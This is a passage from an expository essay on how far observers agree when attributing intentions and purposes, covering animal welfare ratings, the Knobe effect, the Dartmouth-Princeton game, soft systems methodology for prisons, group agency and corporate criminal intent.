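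However, observers can agree in this sense while holding opposite opinions. Suppose one observer scores three pigs 80, 50 and 20 for "playful", and another scores the same pigs 75, 50 and 25 for "frantic". Once rescaled, the two sets of scores match perfectly, even though one observer thinks the first pig is enjoying itself and the other thinks it is in distress. Researchers have to compare the words afterwards to detect this. In practice, observers have tended to choose words with compatible meanings, with terms such as "confident" and "curious" at one end and "timid" and "nervous" at the other.

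This set-up gives observers fewer framing assumptions than any of the experiments with shapes. The pig's skin marks the boundary of the system, but nobody gives observers a list of possible goals or moods. Even so, Wemelsfelder and colleagues (2012) found that pig farmers, vets and animal activists, whose interests differ, characterised the same pigs in broadly similar ways.

Background information about the animals can still change observers' scores. Tuyttens and colleagues (2014) gave students different information about the same footage, and the students judged hens more favourably if they believed the hens came from an organic farm. A group that had all heard the same story about the farm might agree closely and share the same error.

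Researchers therefore need other evidence about the animal. Stockman and colleagues (2011) filmed cattle during road transport. Observers described the animals as more agitated on their first journeys than on later ones, and the animals' heart rates and body temperatures were also higher on the first journeys. Rutherford and colleagues (2012) gave some pigs azaperone, a sedative that farmers use to reduce fear and fighting, and gave others salt water. They then filmed the pigs in unfamiliar surroundings. Observers who didn't know which pigs had received the drug described the treated ones as more confident.

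So the observers' words reflected a real change in the pigs, which no experiment with triangles could have shown. But azaperone also affects how a pig moves. A treated pig that felt as frightened as an untreated one but moved more slowly might have looked confident to every observer. Researchers could test this by offering each pig a choice that fear would affect, such as whether to leave a familiar pen for food in a strange one.

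## Experiments on judging other people

The experiment that most directly tested whether observers agree in their judgments of other people found a lot of agreement. One might expect less agreement about people than about pigs or triangles, because people can refuse food out of politeness or break a rule to help their team, and the observers judging them have manners and teams of their own.

### Agreement about everyday acts

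In 1997 the psychologist Bertram Malle and the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people to read descriptions of 20 behaviours and rate how intentional each one was, from 0 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"). Malle and Nelson (2003) report the results in *Judging Mens Rea*. Any two participants' ratings had an average correlation of 0.64, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. The average correlation between one participant's ratings and those of the rest of the group was 0.80. About half of the participants first read a definition of acting intentionally as having a reason for what one does and choosing to do it, but this had no effect on how well they agreed.

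Malle and Nelson also give an inter-rater reliability of 0.99. This looks like almost perfect agreement, but it describes the group's average rather than its members. For n raters whose ratings have an average correlation of r,

reliability = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

About 56 raters are enough to reach 0.99 if r is 0.64, and about 230 are enough if r is only 0.3. So the 0.99 means that a second group of the same size would probably produce nearly the same averages, and the 0.64 is a better guide to how much two people agree.

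Even the 0.64 correlation can overstate agreement. If one person rates every act two points higher than another does, their ratings still correlate perfectly. The figure also depends on which acts are on the list. People who disagree about every borderline case will still show a high correlation if the list contains plenty of clear ones, such as tripping on a kerb and writing a letter.

Chandrashekar's *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality* reports two preregistered replications, with 46 and 817 participants. Agreement was again high, and the definition again made no detectable difference. Participants who took the actor's point of view gave higher ratings on average than those who took an observer's, a difference that a correlation can fail to show.

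People seem to agree partly because they apply the same test. Malle and Knobe asked 159 students what it means to do something intentionally. Between them, the students mentioned wanting an outcome, believing that the act would lead to it, deciding to act, and being aware of acting. They didn't mention skill, but a later experiment suggests that they took it for granted. Participants read about a man called David who wants a coin to land on tails, and it does. Only 3% thought that he had made it land on tails intentionally when the story said that he had never done better than chance, compared with 76% when it said that he could almost always do it. Yet among participants who read that David knew what tails stood for and wanted that result, 81% said that he had tried. Intending a result is therefore different from bringing it about intentionally, and two people who seem to disagree may be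 judging different things.

Observers can also mean the same thing by "intentional" and still disagree, because they assume different explanations. *People's Folk Theory of Behavior* (Malle, 1997) describes an experiment with two ambiguous acts, "Anne drove above the speed limit" and "Vince interrupted his mother". Some participants read the act with a reason for it, and others read it with a cause that involved no decision. A reason might be that Anne wanted to catch a train, and a cause might be that her speedometer had failed. The first group judged the acts intentional and the second judged them unintentional. In ordinary life, observers have to guess the explanation for themselves.

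Sometimes people are describing different events. Malle reports an unpublished study in which pairs of students talked to get to know each other, then wrote down what had been going on for themselves and for their partners. On average they listed 5.7 things nobody else could observe, such as feelings, for themselves and 3.5 for their partners. Malle suggests that some quarrels persist because one person is talking about how hurt she felt and the other about her yelling.

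An observer who doubts somebody's stated reason can check whether it fits the other facts. In another of Malle's examples, Anne says she went to the kitchen to get water for Ben's plants. Ben might ask since when she has cared about his plants, or point out that it was four in the morning.

### The last apple

Ben's questions assume that he can recognise an inconsistency. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen argued that nobody can do this without referring to something outside the person's choices, such as their objectives, values or norms.

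In his best-known example, a guest at dinner has a choice between taking the only apple left in the fruit basket and taking nothing. She takes nothing. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. Let x be taking nothing, y taking the first apple and z taking the second, and let C be what she chooses from a menu. Then

C({x, y}) = {x} and C({x, y, z}) = {y}.

This looks irrational. She prefers nothing (x) to the apple (y) when those are the only options, but prefers the same apple to nothing when there is also a second apple, which she doesn't take. This violates economists' usual assumption that whatever a person picks from a long menu, she will also pick from a shorter menu that still contains it.

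Her choices won't seem odd to anyone who was taught not to take the last apple. On the short menu, y means "take the last apple", while on the long one it means "take an apple and leave one". If we count these as different options, a single ranking explains both choices. She most prefers to take an apple and leave one for somebody else, then to take nothing, then to take the last apple.

The observer has to decide which details of an option matter. Manners make the number of apples left relevant, but not the colour of the plates. Describing every option in full would not solve the problem, because a full description would include the time, the weather and the colour of the plates. No option would then ever appear on two menus, so no choices could be inconsistent. This would be as empty as crediting the guest with the goal of doing whatever she does.

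Suppose two people watch the guest at several dinners. One has never heard of the rule about the last apple and decides she is fickle. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, he attributes to her planner what belongs in her reward. The other thinks she likes apples and is polite. They have seen the same choices, and more dinners of the same kind won't settle their disagreement, but they could test their explanations by leaving her alone in the kitchen with one apple. If she likes apples and cares only about being polite to others at the table, she will probably eat it.

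An observer who knows the local rule can still misjudge the guest, because she may not have been following it. If she wasn't hungry, hosts who all know the rule could agree that she was being polite and all be wrong. This problem hardly arises with shapes. In Baker and colleagues' mazes, a goal object is the same option no matter how many other objects there are.

### One game, two colleges

In the apple example, one observer knows something the other doesn't. Two observers can also know the same rules but want different teams to win.

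In November 1951 Dartmouth and Princeton, two American colleges, played a rough game of football. Princeton's star player left the field with a broken nose, and a Dartmouth player left with a broken leg. Princeton's student newspaper put most of the blame on Dartmouth. Dartmouth's newspaper replied that Princeton's coach had stirred up his players by claiming that Dartmouth was out to get their star.

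For *They Saw a Game* (1954), Hastorf and Cantril gave a questionnaire to 163 Dartmouth and 161 Princeton students a week after the game. Later they showed a film of it to 48 students at Dartmouth and 49 at Princeton, who marked every rule infraction they saw.

| | Dartmouth students | Princeton students |
|---|---|---|
| The game was "rough and dirty" | 42% | 93% |
| The game was "rough and fair" (an answer that students wrote in themselves) | 39% | 3% |
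| Dartmouth started the rough play | 36% | 86% |
| Both teams started it | 53% | 11% |
| People accused Dartmouth because Princeton's star got hurt | 70% | 23% |
| People accused Dartmouth to prevent a repetition | 2% | 46% |
| Average number of infractions by Dartmouth seen in the film | 4.3 | 9.8 |
| Average number of infractions by Princeton seen in the film | 4.4 | 4.2 |

Students at both colleges who watched the film counted about four infractions by Princeton, but Princeton students counted more than twice as many by Dartmouth as Dartmouth students did. Princeton students also called about two thirds of the Dartmouth infractions they counted flagrant, compared with about half for Dartmouth students. So the average Princeton student saw six or seven flagrant infractions by Dartmouth, and the average Dartmouth student saw about two.

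Students disagreed a great deal with others at their own college, though people often retell this study as a story about two camps. Judging by the standard deviations, a student's college accounts for only a little over a quarter of the variation in how many Dartmouth infractions students counted. If the counts followed a bell curve, two Princeton students picked at random would have differed by about six infractions on average, which is more than the gap between the two colleges' averages. Students at the two colleges counted similar numbers of Princeton infractions on average, but they may not have marked the same ones. One student may have marked a late tackle and another a shove.

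Hastorf and Cantril also asked students why anyone had made the charges against Dartmouth. Most Dartmouth students said that Princeton was upset about its star, while the most common answer at Princeton was that people wanted to stop such things from happening again. When asked whether there was any truth in the charges, 57% of Dartmouth students and 4% of Princeton students said no. But the students had different charges in mind. At Dartmouth, 71% understood the charge to be that the team had tried to "get" the star, compared with 47% at Princeton, and Princeton students more often mentioned the milder charge of unnecessary roughness. Some of the students who disagreed about whether the charges were true would probably have agreed if they had been considering the same one.

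Hastorf and Cantril say in a footnote that their study implies nothing about who was to blame, but Boon and Davies (1996), in *Extra-stimulus influences on eyewitness perception and recall*, describe it as a study of judgements of culpability. Their description is understandable, because a student who ticks "flagrant" is both reporting what she saw and condemning it, and the questionnaire had no way to record one without the other.

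Hastorf and Cantril conclude that there is no game "out there" for people to observe, and that the different versions of it were equally real to the people who held them. As evidence, they mention a Dartmouth alumnus who watched the film, couldn't find the infractions he had heard about, and sent a telegram asking for the part he thought had been cut out. But whether part of the film was missing was a matter of fact, and the alumnus evidently thought so too, since he offered to splice it back in. The experiment shows that people notice and count different things, but not that there was nothing for them to be right or wrong about.

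### One film, two protests

Dartmouth and Princeton students were not randomly assigned to their colleges, so they might have differed in some way besides loyalty. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2011), in *They Saw a Protest*, removed part of this uncertainty by varying what they told viewers about a video of a demonstration. Half of the viewers believed that the demonstrators were protesting against abortion outside a clinic. The other half believed that they were protesting outside a campus recruitment centre against "don't ask, don't tell", the policy that barred openly gay people from the American armed forces.

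The participants played jurors in a lawsuit. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *I see "They Saw a Protest"*, the protesters were suing the police for breaking up the demonstration, and the police claimed that the protesters had threatened onlookers and blocked their way into the building. The jurors had to decide whether the protesters had broken a law that the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy summarises as a ban on intentionally interfering with, obstructing, intimidating or threatening people who want to enter or leave.

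Kahan and his co-authors were studying what they call cultural cognition, the unconscious influence of people's group commitments on how they perceive legally relevant facts. All participants watched the same video. Those who had heard the same story but held opposing cultural outlooks disagreed sharply about whether the protesters had obstructed and threatened pedestrians. So did those who shared an outlook but had heard different stories, and their disagreement must have come from the story.

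Viewers could reasonably have used the story to interpret the film. Someone who knows from experience that one kind of protester often blocks doorways may sensibly see an unclear movement near a doorway as an attempt to block it, just as Ben in the lamp example interpreted the first ten moves in light of the devices he thought possible. That would explain why the story mattered. It would explain why people who had heard the same story disagreed only if their experience of such protesters had also differed, and they couldn't tell from the film whose experience was the better guide.

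Kahan and colleagues describe the disputed points as facts, but applying the legal terms already means attributing purposes or intentions to people. A camera can record that a man stood in a doorway, but saying that he obstructed a woman assumes that she was trying to get in, and saying that he threatened her requires interpreting what he meant her to think. If the jurors had also marked where each protester stood, second by second, we would know whether they disagreed about the man's position or only about his purpose.

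### The chairman who did not care

In the next experiments, the participants learn what a man knows and cares about by reading a short story, so they can't disagree about what happened.

In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories about the chairman of a company. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. They start the programme, and it harms the environment. Of the people who read this story, 82% said that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. The second story was the same except that "help" replaced "harm", and 77% of the people who read it said that he had not helped the environment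 intentionally.

He then gave 42 more people a military story, in which a lieutenant who cares only about taking a hill gives an order that moves soldiers either into or out of the line of fire. When the order moved them into danger, 77% said the lieutenant had done this intentionally, and when it moved them to safety, 70% said he had not done so intentionally.

These samples were small and came from one park. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, presented the chairman's story to a random sample of 2,295 people from the German population, each of whom heard one version. Of those who heard the harm version, 90.5% said he had harmed the environment intentionally. Of those who heard the help version, 92.5% said he had not helped it intentionally. The difference was larger than in nearly all earlier studies.

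People agree well about whether the chairman acted intentionally, although the effect is sometimes taken to show that they judge intentions unreliably. Two Germans who heard the same version would give the same answer about 84% of the time, averaged over the two versions. Chance agreement is about 50%, so kappa is about 0.69. If the two had heard different versions, they would give the same answer only 16% of the time. Changing "harm" to "help" reverses the usual answer, but it doesn't make people who hear the same version much less likely to agree.

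Knobe also asked participants to rate, from 0 to 6, how much blame or praise the chairman and lieutenant deserved. The average was 4.8 for blame when the side effect was harmful, but only 1.4 for praise when it was helpful. The more blame or praise participants gave, the more likely they were to call the side effect intentional, with a correlation of 0.53. Knobe suggests that people more readily call a side effect intentional when they think it is bad.

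If he is right, observers with different values should disagree about intentions even when they know exactly what a person was thinking. If the chairman's programme brought wolves back to a valley, and he didn't care about wolves either, a sheep farmer would tend to say that he brought them back intentionally, and a conservationist that he didn't. Knobe's experiments only imply this, because he varied the side effect and not the readers' opinion of it. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues found that the effect varied with gender, migration background and whether someone was a manager, but not with personality. They conclude that no single explanation is likely to fit everyone.

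Researchers still disagree about whether the readers are making a mistake. Those who think so usually argue that the chairman has the same attitude in both stories, but I'm not sure that he does. A man who says he doesn't care about harming the environment has shown that he will harm it for money, while one who says he doesn't care about helping it might still refuse a programme that did damage. One could test this by continuing the second story so that the vice-president returns with a more profitable programme that would poison a river. If readers expect the helpful chairman to hesitate and the harmful one to accept, they have inferred different attitudes from the two stories, as some of Knobe's critics suggest. If they expect both men to accept, "intentionally" expresses their disapproval and doesn't help anyone predict what either man will do next.

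### Intention and blame in ten societies

Nearly all the participants so far lived in Western countries, where law and custom give great weight to intentions. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) presented stories to 322 people in ten societies. Eight were traditional small-scale societies, including hunter-gatherers, herders and people who grow their food in gardens. The other two, Los Angeles and the rural community of Storozhnitsa, were Western.

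In the stories, a person hits someone, poisons a village well, steals a bag or breaks a food taboo. Some versions presented the act as deliberate and others as an accident, such as picking up the wrong bag. Other versions did not state the intention but gave the person a motive to do it or a motive not to. Each participant heard four stories and judged how bad the act was, how much punishment the person deserved and what others would think of the person. The two ways of suggesting intention had similar effects, so Barrett and colleagues combined them.

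Across all ten societies, a suggestion of intention multiplied the odds of a more severe judgement by 5. For example, if half of the participants would call an accidental act at least "bad", about 83% (odds of 5 to 1) would do so if the act seemed intentional. The factor was 20 for theft and 7 for poisoning, but only 1.5 for the food taboo, which could have been due to chance.

Intention mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and had no significant overall effect among the Himba or on Yasawa, in the Pacific. Barrett and colleagues mention that in some contexts people in Yasawa's part of the Pacific follow norms against speculating about other people's reasons. The societies differed most over theft. They differed least over the food taboo, because almost all of them gave intention little weight there.

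In a second set of stories, one person hits another but has a possible excuse. Virtually every society, including Yasawa, strongly excused people who hit someone in self-defence or to reach a bucket and put out a fire. Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa also strongly excused people who were insane or who wrongly thought they were breaking up a fight, but Yasawa did not excuse them at all. No society excused an attacker who sincerely believed that hitting a weak man would toughen him up.

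Barrett and colleagues conclude that people in every society take reasons for action into account somewhere, but do not all do so in the same way or for the same offences. This is a result about blame, because in many of the stories the experimenters told participants that an act was an accident, and participants who agreed that it was could still disagree about whether that excused it. The researchers also asked how intentional the act was, and found that answers to factual questions like this one clustered separately from the three moral judgements, which went together. The same separation exists in Los Angeles, where a driver who didn't realise how fast she was going still has to pay the fine. Fining her doesn't show that the police can't tell an accident from a decision.

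The anthropologist Dan Sperber, in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment*, objected to both the theory and the method of the study. Fieldwork in Madagascar gives a more specific reason for caution. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, found that Malagasy people expect incest to bring catastrophe even if the couple did not know they were related, and that the whole community has to repair the damage. They also found that these people understood intention perfectly well when reasoning about other offences, and even about incest. An observer who looked only at the consequences might miss this and conclude that intentions meant nothing to them. The Malagasy were considering both who was to blame and what would become of society if such things happened.

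A review of this research, *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, points out that people everywhere judge some matters by actions and outcomes alone, so a society could in principle judge everything that way. Barrett and colleagues found no such society among the ten they visited. Even on Yasawa, people's judgement of a man who hit somebody depended on why he did it.

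### Comparing people with shapes

Only Malle and Knobe's rating experiment and its replications directly report how closely one person's judgements of intention match another's. Hastorf and Cantril compared the averages of two colleges. Those averages can differ even if most of the disagreement is between students at the same college, and they can match even if students mark different incidents. Kahan and colleagues compared groups that had different outlooks and were told different stories. Readers have to work out the agreement about Knobe's chairman from the percentages of people who gave each answer. Barrett and colleagues compared how much weight societies give to intention, so two neighbours on Yasawa may still disagree with each other as much as two in Los Angeles.

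None of these experiments used the same scale for people and shapes. The 94% agreement that Heider and Simmel's big triangle was aggressive, compared with 84% for the chairman, therefore doesn't show that triangles are easier to judge. Heider and Simmel sorted free descriptions into broad groups afterwards, while the Germans had to answer yes or no to a much harder question. Comparing the 84% with the agreement on why the triangles fought would make the chairman look easier to judge.

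A fairer test would use a recording of two people crossing a square, one perhaps following the other. One group would watch the recording, a second would watch two discs moving along the same paths, and a third would watch the recording after hearing that the person behind was a police officer and the person in front a protester. Everyone would rate the clip on a scale from "moving independently" to "chasing", as in Varrier and colleagues' experiment. If the first group agreed less than the second, the mere fact that viewers were judging people would make agreement harder. If agreement fell only in the third group, the cause would be viewers' existing opinions of police officers and protesters.

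## Disputes over the purpose of organisations

Managers of the same organisation tend to give different answers when asked to explain its purpose. Observers may therefore disagree about that purpose, even though organisations usually publish a statement of what they are for.

In the Institute for Systems Engineering leaflet *Soft Systems Methodology (SSM)* (2025), Brian Wilson describes a real case in which analysts wanted to measure value for money in the prison service. They could work out the costs fairly easily, but to measure value they had to know what a prison is for. Some people said that it removes offenders' rights and privileges (punishment), others that it controls contact between offenders and the public (security) or teaches offenders society's norms and values (rehabilitation). Many gave a mixture of these answers.

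### Why Checkland gave up on one objective

Wilson belonged to a department at Lancaster University that set out in the 1960s to apply systems engineering to management. A systems engineer names a system, defines its objective and then designs the system to meet it. In *Soft Systems Methodology*, a retrospective on thirty years of this work, Checkland (2000) recalls that he and his colleagues kept failing at the first two steps, and that the difficulty of naming the system and defining its objectives was usually why managers had a problem.

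One of Checkland's examples is Europe's Common Agricultural Policy. The Treaty of Rome gave it several objectives, which he sums up as three of equal importance: to raise farm productivity, to protect farm jobs and to give consumers the best possible service. (The treaty's wording is a fair standard of living for farmers, not jobs.) He argues that progress toward any one of these sets back the other two. One could say that the policy's real objective is to keep a politically acceptable balance among the three, but Checkland points out that such an objective is of little use to an engineer.

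He made the mistake himself when a director of the British Aircraft Corporation asked for help with Concorde. He and a colleague assumed that Concorde was an engineering project. Later he saw that they could equally have treated it as a political one, because Britain wanted to join the European Common Market and President de Gaulle had made the aircraft a test of British sincerity. An engineer would count a two-year delay as a failure, but a diplomat might not mind it so long as Britain didn't pull out.

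### Stating a purpose and the belief behind it

Checkland's group developed soft systems methodology in response. It starts from the idea that people have different worldviews, or settled tendencies to see the world in a particular way. Checkland and Poulter (2010), in *Soft Systems Methodology*, divide the work into four activities, which overlap in practice:

1. Find out about the situation. The analysts draw it, list the people it affects, and note who has power and why. At one consultancy they discovered that partners who had known the late founder, Tom, had more influence than those who hadn't.
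2. Choose several purposes that seem relevant. For each one, work out what people would have to do if that were the only purpose.
3. Compare these models with the real situation, and ask whether people would like it to be more like each model or less.
4. Look for changes that would be an improvement and that these particular people could accept, and make them.

An analyst can get agreement more easily by leaving people out of the first activity. A senior manager at RAND, an American research corporation, once said that its analysts served a decision-maker who legitimately held power. Checkland and Poulter object that analysts who listen only to the client miss all the other worldviews.

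The analysts write each purpose as a root definition, a statement of what the system does, how and why. Checkland and Poulter give the example of a householder who paints a garden fence by hand to improve the look of the property. The definition has to state a worldview because the activity alone doesn't determine what counts as success. The householder may judge the job by how the fence looks or by whether the neighbours complain, so two people could agree that this is a system for painting a fence but disagree about whether it works.

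To check a definition, analysts use the mnemonic CATWOE. IfSE applies it to the security view of a prison:

| Element | What the analyst has to state | Security view of a prison |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Who benefits or suffers | Offenders and the public |
| Actors | Who does the work | Left open, but could be prison officers |
| Transformation | What changes | Contact between offenders and the public comes under control |
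| Worldview | The belief that makes this sensible | Overseeing permitted contact, and acting on what one sees, will control it |
| Owner | Who could stop or change it | The prison establishment |
| Environment | What it takes as given | Home Office constraints |

Wilson uses "worldview" both for a general outlook, which he labels "security", and for the narrower belief that overseeing contact will control it. Somebody could hold the narrower belief and still think that prisons exist to punish, so an analyst who wants to know whether two people agree has to ask about both.

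Punishment and rehabilitation need definitions of their own. Checkland and Poulter would test each one by whether the intended change happens, whether it uses as few resources as possible, and whether it serves a longer-term aim. For a prison, the first and last of these tests might look like this:

| Purpose | Did the change happen? | Did it serve the longer-term aim? |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Offenders lost the rights that the court took away, for as long as it ordered | Victims and the public think that justice was done |
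| Rehabilitation | Offenders came to accept society's norms | Fewer of them reoffend after release |
| Public protection | Nobody escaped or made forbidden contact | Fewer people outside come to harm |

Suppose two prisons each cost £12 million a year and each release 200 people. Nobody escapes from the first, but 120 of the people it releases reoffend. The second lets prisoners go out to work. Four of them run away, and 80 of those released reoffend. The first prison costs £150,000 for each released person who does not reoffend, and the second costs £100,000, so the second is better value for rehabilitation. It is worse at keeping offenders under control during their sentences, and anyone who wants prison to be a punishment may object to prisoners going out to work. Two inspectors could therefore accept all these figures and still rank the prisons differently, if they disagree about what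 prisons are for.

Checkland and Poulter don't expect discussion to remove such differences. They look for an accommodation, a version of the situation that people with conflicting worldviews can all live with. For instance, the three camps might agree to let prisoners work outside the prison with electronic tags during the last three months of a sentence. One camp would accept this because work prepares prisoners for release, another because the tag shows where they are, and the third because the sentence is no shorter. They would agree on what to do but not on what a prison is for, so a unanimous decision is weak evidence that the people who made it agree on the organisation's purpose.

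To write a root definition, an analyst has to state most of her framing assumptions. The owner and the environment mark the system's boundary, the transformation is its action, and the "why" is its goal. But she doesn't have to name a rival explanation. Checkland and Poulter assume that every such situation contains people who are trying to act purposefully, and their procedure has no step for checking whether habit would predict a prison's behaviour just as well as purpose.

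By their account, the method rests on hundreds of studies. These are good evidence that people in one organisation can state incompatible purposes and still agree on a change, but they can't show that the method produced the agreement. Checkland himself argued in 1972 that if a user reports that the method worked, nobody knows whether improvising would have worked better, and that if it failed, the user may have been incompetent. He and Poulter ask researchers to declare their framework beforehand so that outsiders can trace how they reached their conclusions, which is a weaker requirement than that others be able to repeat the result.

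Such studies also do not measure whether observers agree. To measure this, several analysts would have to write root definitions separately from the same interviews and then compare them. Without this comparison, it is hard to know how much of the division into punishment, security and rehabilitation came from the people in the prison service and how much from the analyst who sorted their answers.

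### "What it does"

Vanguard Method's *Peter Checkland* quotes the systems theorist Michael C. Jackson, who adds "university of crime" to the usual purposes of a prison. Some prisoners may learn burglary there, although no government opens a prison for that purpose. Jackson treats this as one more idea for exploring what goes on in a real prison. The British management consultant Stafford Beer seems to go further with his dictum that the purpose of a system is what it does. His *What is cybernetics?* (2002), the text of an address at the University of Valladolid, recommends the dictum as a better starting point than the good intentions people attribute to a system.

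Beer had already used the dictum in his 1979 book *The Heart of Enterprise*. In one example, his garage waits so long for spare parts that his car develops other faults before they arrive. The manufacturer may have wanted to tie up as little money as possible in stock, but Beer saw a system for not supplying spare parts. He admitted that such examples might be absurd, but took them to support the idea that "purpose is imputed to a system by its observer". This is close to Checkland's view, although Checkland and Poulter class Beer's model of organisations with the "hard" approaches, which treat systems as things in the world and ignore conflicts of worldview.

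In 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander objected that the dictum turns every failure and side effect into a purpose. A cancer hospital that cures two thirds of its patients isn't trying to cure only two thirds, and New York doesn't run buses in order to emit carbon dioxide. His *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (2025; POSIWID abbreviates the dictum) compares how the hospital's managers would act if they wanted to cure as many patients as possible with how they would act if they wanted to cure exactly two thirds. Alexander argues that the managers would eventually adopt a cheap and easy way to cure more patients if somebody offered one, and would fire anyone who suggested driving a recovering alcoholic doctor back to drink to hold the cure rate at 66% when it was about to rise to 70%.

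Nobody has made the second offer, but it is the right kind of intervention for deciding between the two purposes, which fit the hospital's past record equally well but predict different responses. Taken literally, Beer's dictum also implies that no system could ever fail at its purpose, which is the same defect as in crediting the broken thermostat with the goal of sending out "20 degrees".

Most defenders of the dictum that the purpose of a system is what it does meant something weaker: if an organisation keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, one should consider whether it is succeeding at another. Alexander agrees with this. Reddy, in *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does*, defends the dictum as an often useful heuristic. He also sent Alexander the example of the Civil Service, which may see itself as a force for rapid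 innovation but rewards caution and slowness. Alexander would rather say that its purpose is innovation and that bad incentives prevent it. A minister could test this by promoting officials who run successful experiments. Senior officials should welcome the change if Alexander is right, but they will probably find a way around it if they want caution.

Alexander lists nine ways readers interpreted the dictum, from "people follow incentives" to the claim that side effects are secretly the whole purpose. So people who endorse it may mean very different things by it.

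Some of the disagreement was about which groups to count as one system. One reader suggested that San Francisco's homelessness charities exist to collect money, since the city has spent billions and the problem has got worse. Alexander answered that some of these groups build shelters, while others try to stop the police from forcing people into them. Each does what it claims to do, and the results cancel out. An observer who treats them all as one system will see it as preserving homelessness, and will predict each group's actions less accurately than an observer who treats them separately.

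Leah Libresco Sargeant proposed asking whether a system would gladly switch to producing the good effect without the bad one if it could, a test that works well for the hospital. Alexander liked the test but saw a difficulty. If a charity could help the poor just as much without paying its chief executive, the board, the donors and the junior staff would all favour the change, but the chief executive would not. He asks what the charity's purpose is if what it does is a compromise among these people.

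### Whose purpose is it?

Settling a dispute over an organisation's purpose depends partly on whether a group can have purposes of its own. Cummins thinks that some groups can. In a game of doubles tennis, he is willing to call one player's body an agent, and also the team of two, but not the four players who together make the game happen.

Cummins does not say why the four players are left out, but one plausible reason is that they do not share the goal of winning, since the two teams want opposite results. Partners do share it, so when a shot pulls one of them wide, the other moves across to cover the gap. Yet all four players stop and replay the point if a ball rolls in from the next court, so an observer who counts "a fair game" among the candidate goals might call the four an agent too.

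Cummins also thinks that the desires and intentions of protesters chanting in unison are "no more or less real" than his own when he is trying to win at tennis. The chant is weak evidence for this, because people who came for different reasons can shout the same words. An observer would learn more by watching how the crowd responds if the street is closed. A crowd that finds another way to the parliament building is easier to describe as wanting to get there than one that disperses.

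In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit give a stronger argument that a group's attitudes can differ from its members'. They start from a puzzle that legal scholars had noticed in courts with several judges. Suppose a prison has a three-member board, and all three members accept that the prison should open a workshop if and only if training reduces reoffending and the workshop would be secure.

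| | Training reduces reoffending | The workshop would be secure | Open the workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Omar | Yes | No | No |
| Pia | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects what follows from them. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem extends beyond majority voting. For questions connected in this way, no procedure always produces a complete and consistent set of group judgements if it gives every member equal weight and decides each question by the same rule, based only on members' answers to that question.

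The board therefore cannot follow the majority on every question and stay consistent. It could vote on the two conditions and let the answer follow, but it would then open the workshop against the wishes of two of its three members. List and Pettit conclude that a group that keeps its judgements consistent has attitudes of its own, which nobody can work out by taking the majority view on each question. They accept that these attitudes still depend entirely on the members and how they are organised.

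So an observer could predict the board's decision from the voting rule and the members' views on both conditions, but polling them about the workshop itself would give the wrong answer. The minutes could also be misleading. If Omar guesses how the others will vote, he can stop the workshop by voting against the claim that training works, although he believes it. The minutes would then record, as the board's opinion, a view that two of its three members reject.

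In *Organizations as True Believers* (2002), the philosopher Deborah Tollefsen argues that organisations have beliefs in the same sense as people. Her argument is roughly this:

1. People successfully explain and predict what organisations do by attributing beliefs and intentions to them.
2. These attributions are not just shorthand for what the members believe and intend.
3. To be a believer is to be open to successful interpretation of this kind, as Dennett and Davidson held.
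4. So some organisations are believers.

Davidson's demand for language is less of a problem for companies than for the dog, because companies publish statements, although people have to write them. List's objection to Dennett applies to the third step, since someone who treats successful prediction as only evidence of agency can accept the first two steps without accepting the third.

An observer can test the second step by waiting for the members to change. If a firm replaces all of its directors over ten years and still turns down work for tobacco companies, "the firm disapproves of tobacco" predicts its behaviour better than the opinions of its original directors do. A rule against such work in the firm's constitution would predict the same refusals without reference to disapproval, so the observer would want to see whether the refusals continue if the directors delete the rule.

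Alexander's charity may have no procedure for combining what its board, staff and chief executive want into one consistent set of aims. If so, observers who argue about its real purpose have nothing to find beyond what each party wants and how much power each has.

### Intention by legal rule

Courts sometimes have to decide whether a company intended something, because many crimes require intention and companies can be defendants. Judges and legislators have therefore made rules about whose state of mind counts as the company's.

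In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a supermarket had charged a customer full price for washing powder advertised at a discount, because the branch manager hadn't checked the shelves. The House of Lords decided that his fault was not the company's, since he was not one of the people who directed it. American federal courts have taken a broader approach since a railway case in 1909. They attribute an employee's intention to the company if the employee was doing his job and meant, at least in part, to benefit the company. Under Australia's Criminal Code of 1995, a company has the intention if it authorised or permitted the offence, which a prosecutor can establish by proving that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence.

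Suppose a bank branch manager opens false accounts to meet a sales target, and the directors know nothing about it.

| Rule | Where the court looks for the intention | Did the bank intend the fraud? |
|---|---|---|
| English "directing mind" rule | The people who direct the company | No |
| American federal rule | Any employee doing his job, partly for the company's benefit | Yes |
| Australian Criminal Code | The board, a senior manager or the corporate culture | It depends on the bank's culture |

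Lawyers from the three countries could agree about everything that happened at the branch and still give three different answers. Lawyers who apply the same rule will mostly give the same answer because they share that rule. In 2023 the British Parliament made companies liable for economic crimes that their senior managers commit within the scope of their authority. A company could therefore be innocent of a senior manager's fraud one year and guilty of the same kind of fraud the next, although nothing inside the company had changed.

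Such conventions are useful because courts have to reach verdicts and companies need to know in advance what they will be held responsible for. Courts still need evidence, especially in Australia, where a jury may have to find out how the bank really treats managers who miss their targets. But a customer who wants to know whether other branches are opening false accounts will learn little from the legal finding that the bank intended the fraud, and more from asking whether it has changed the sales targets.

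## Surveys of how people and researchers describe robots and chatbots

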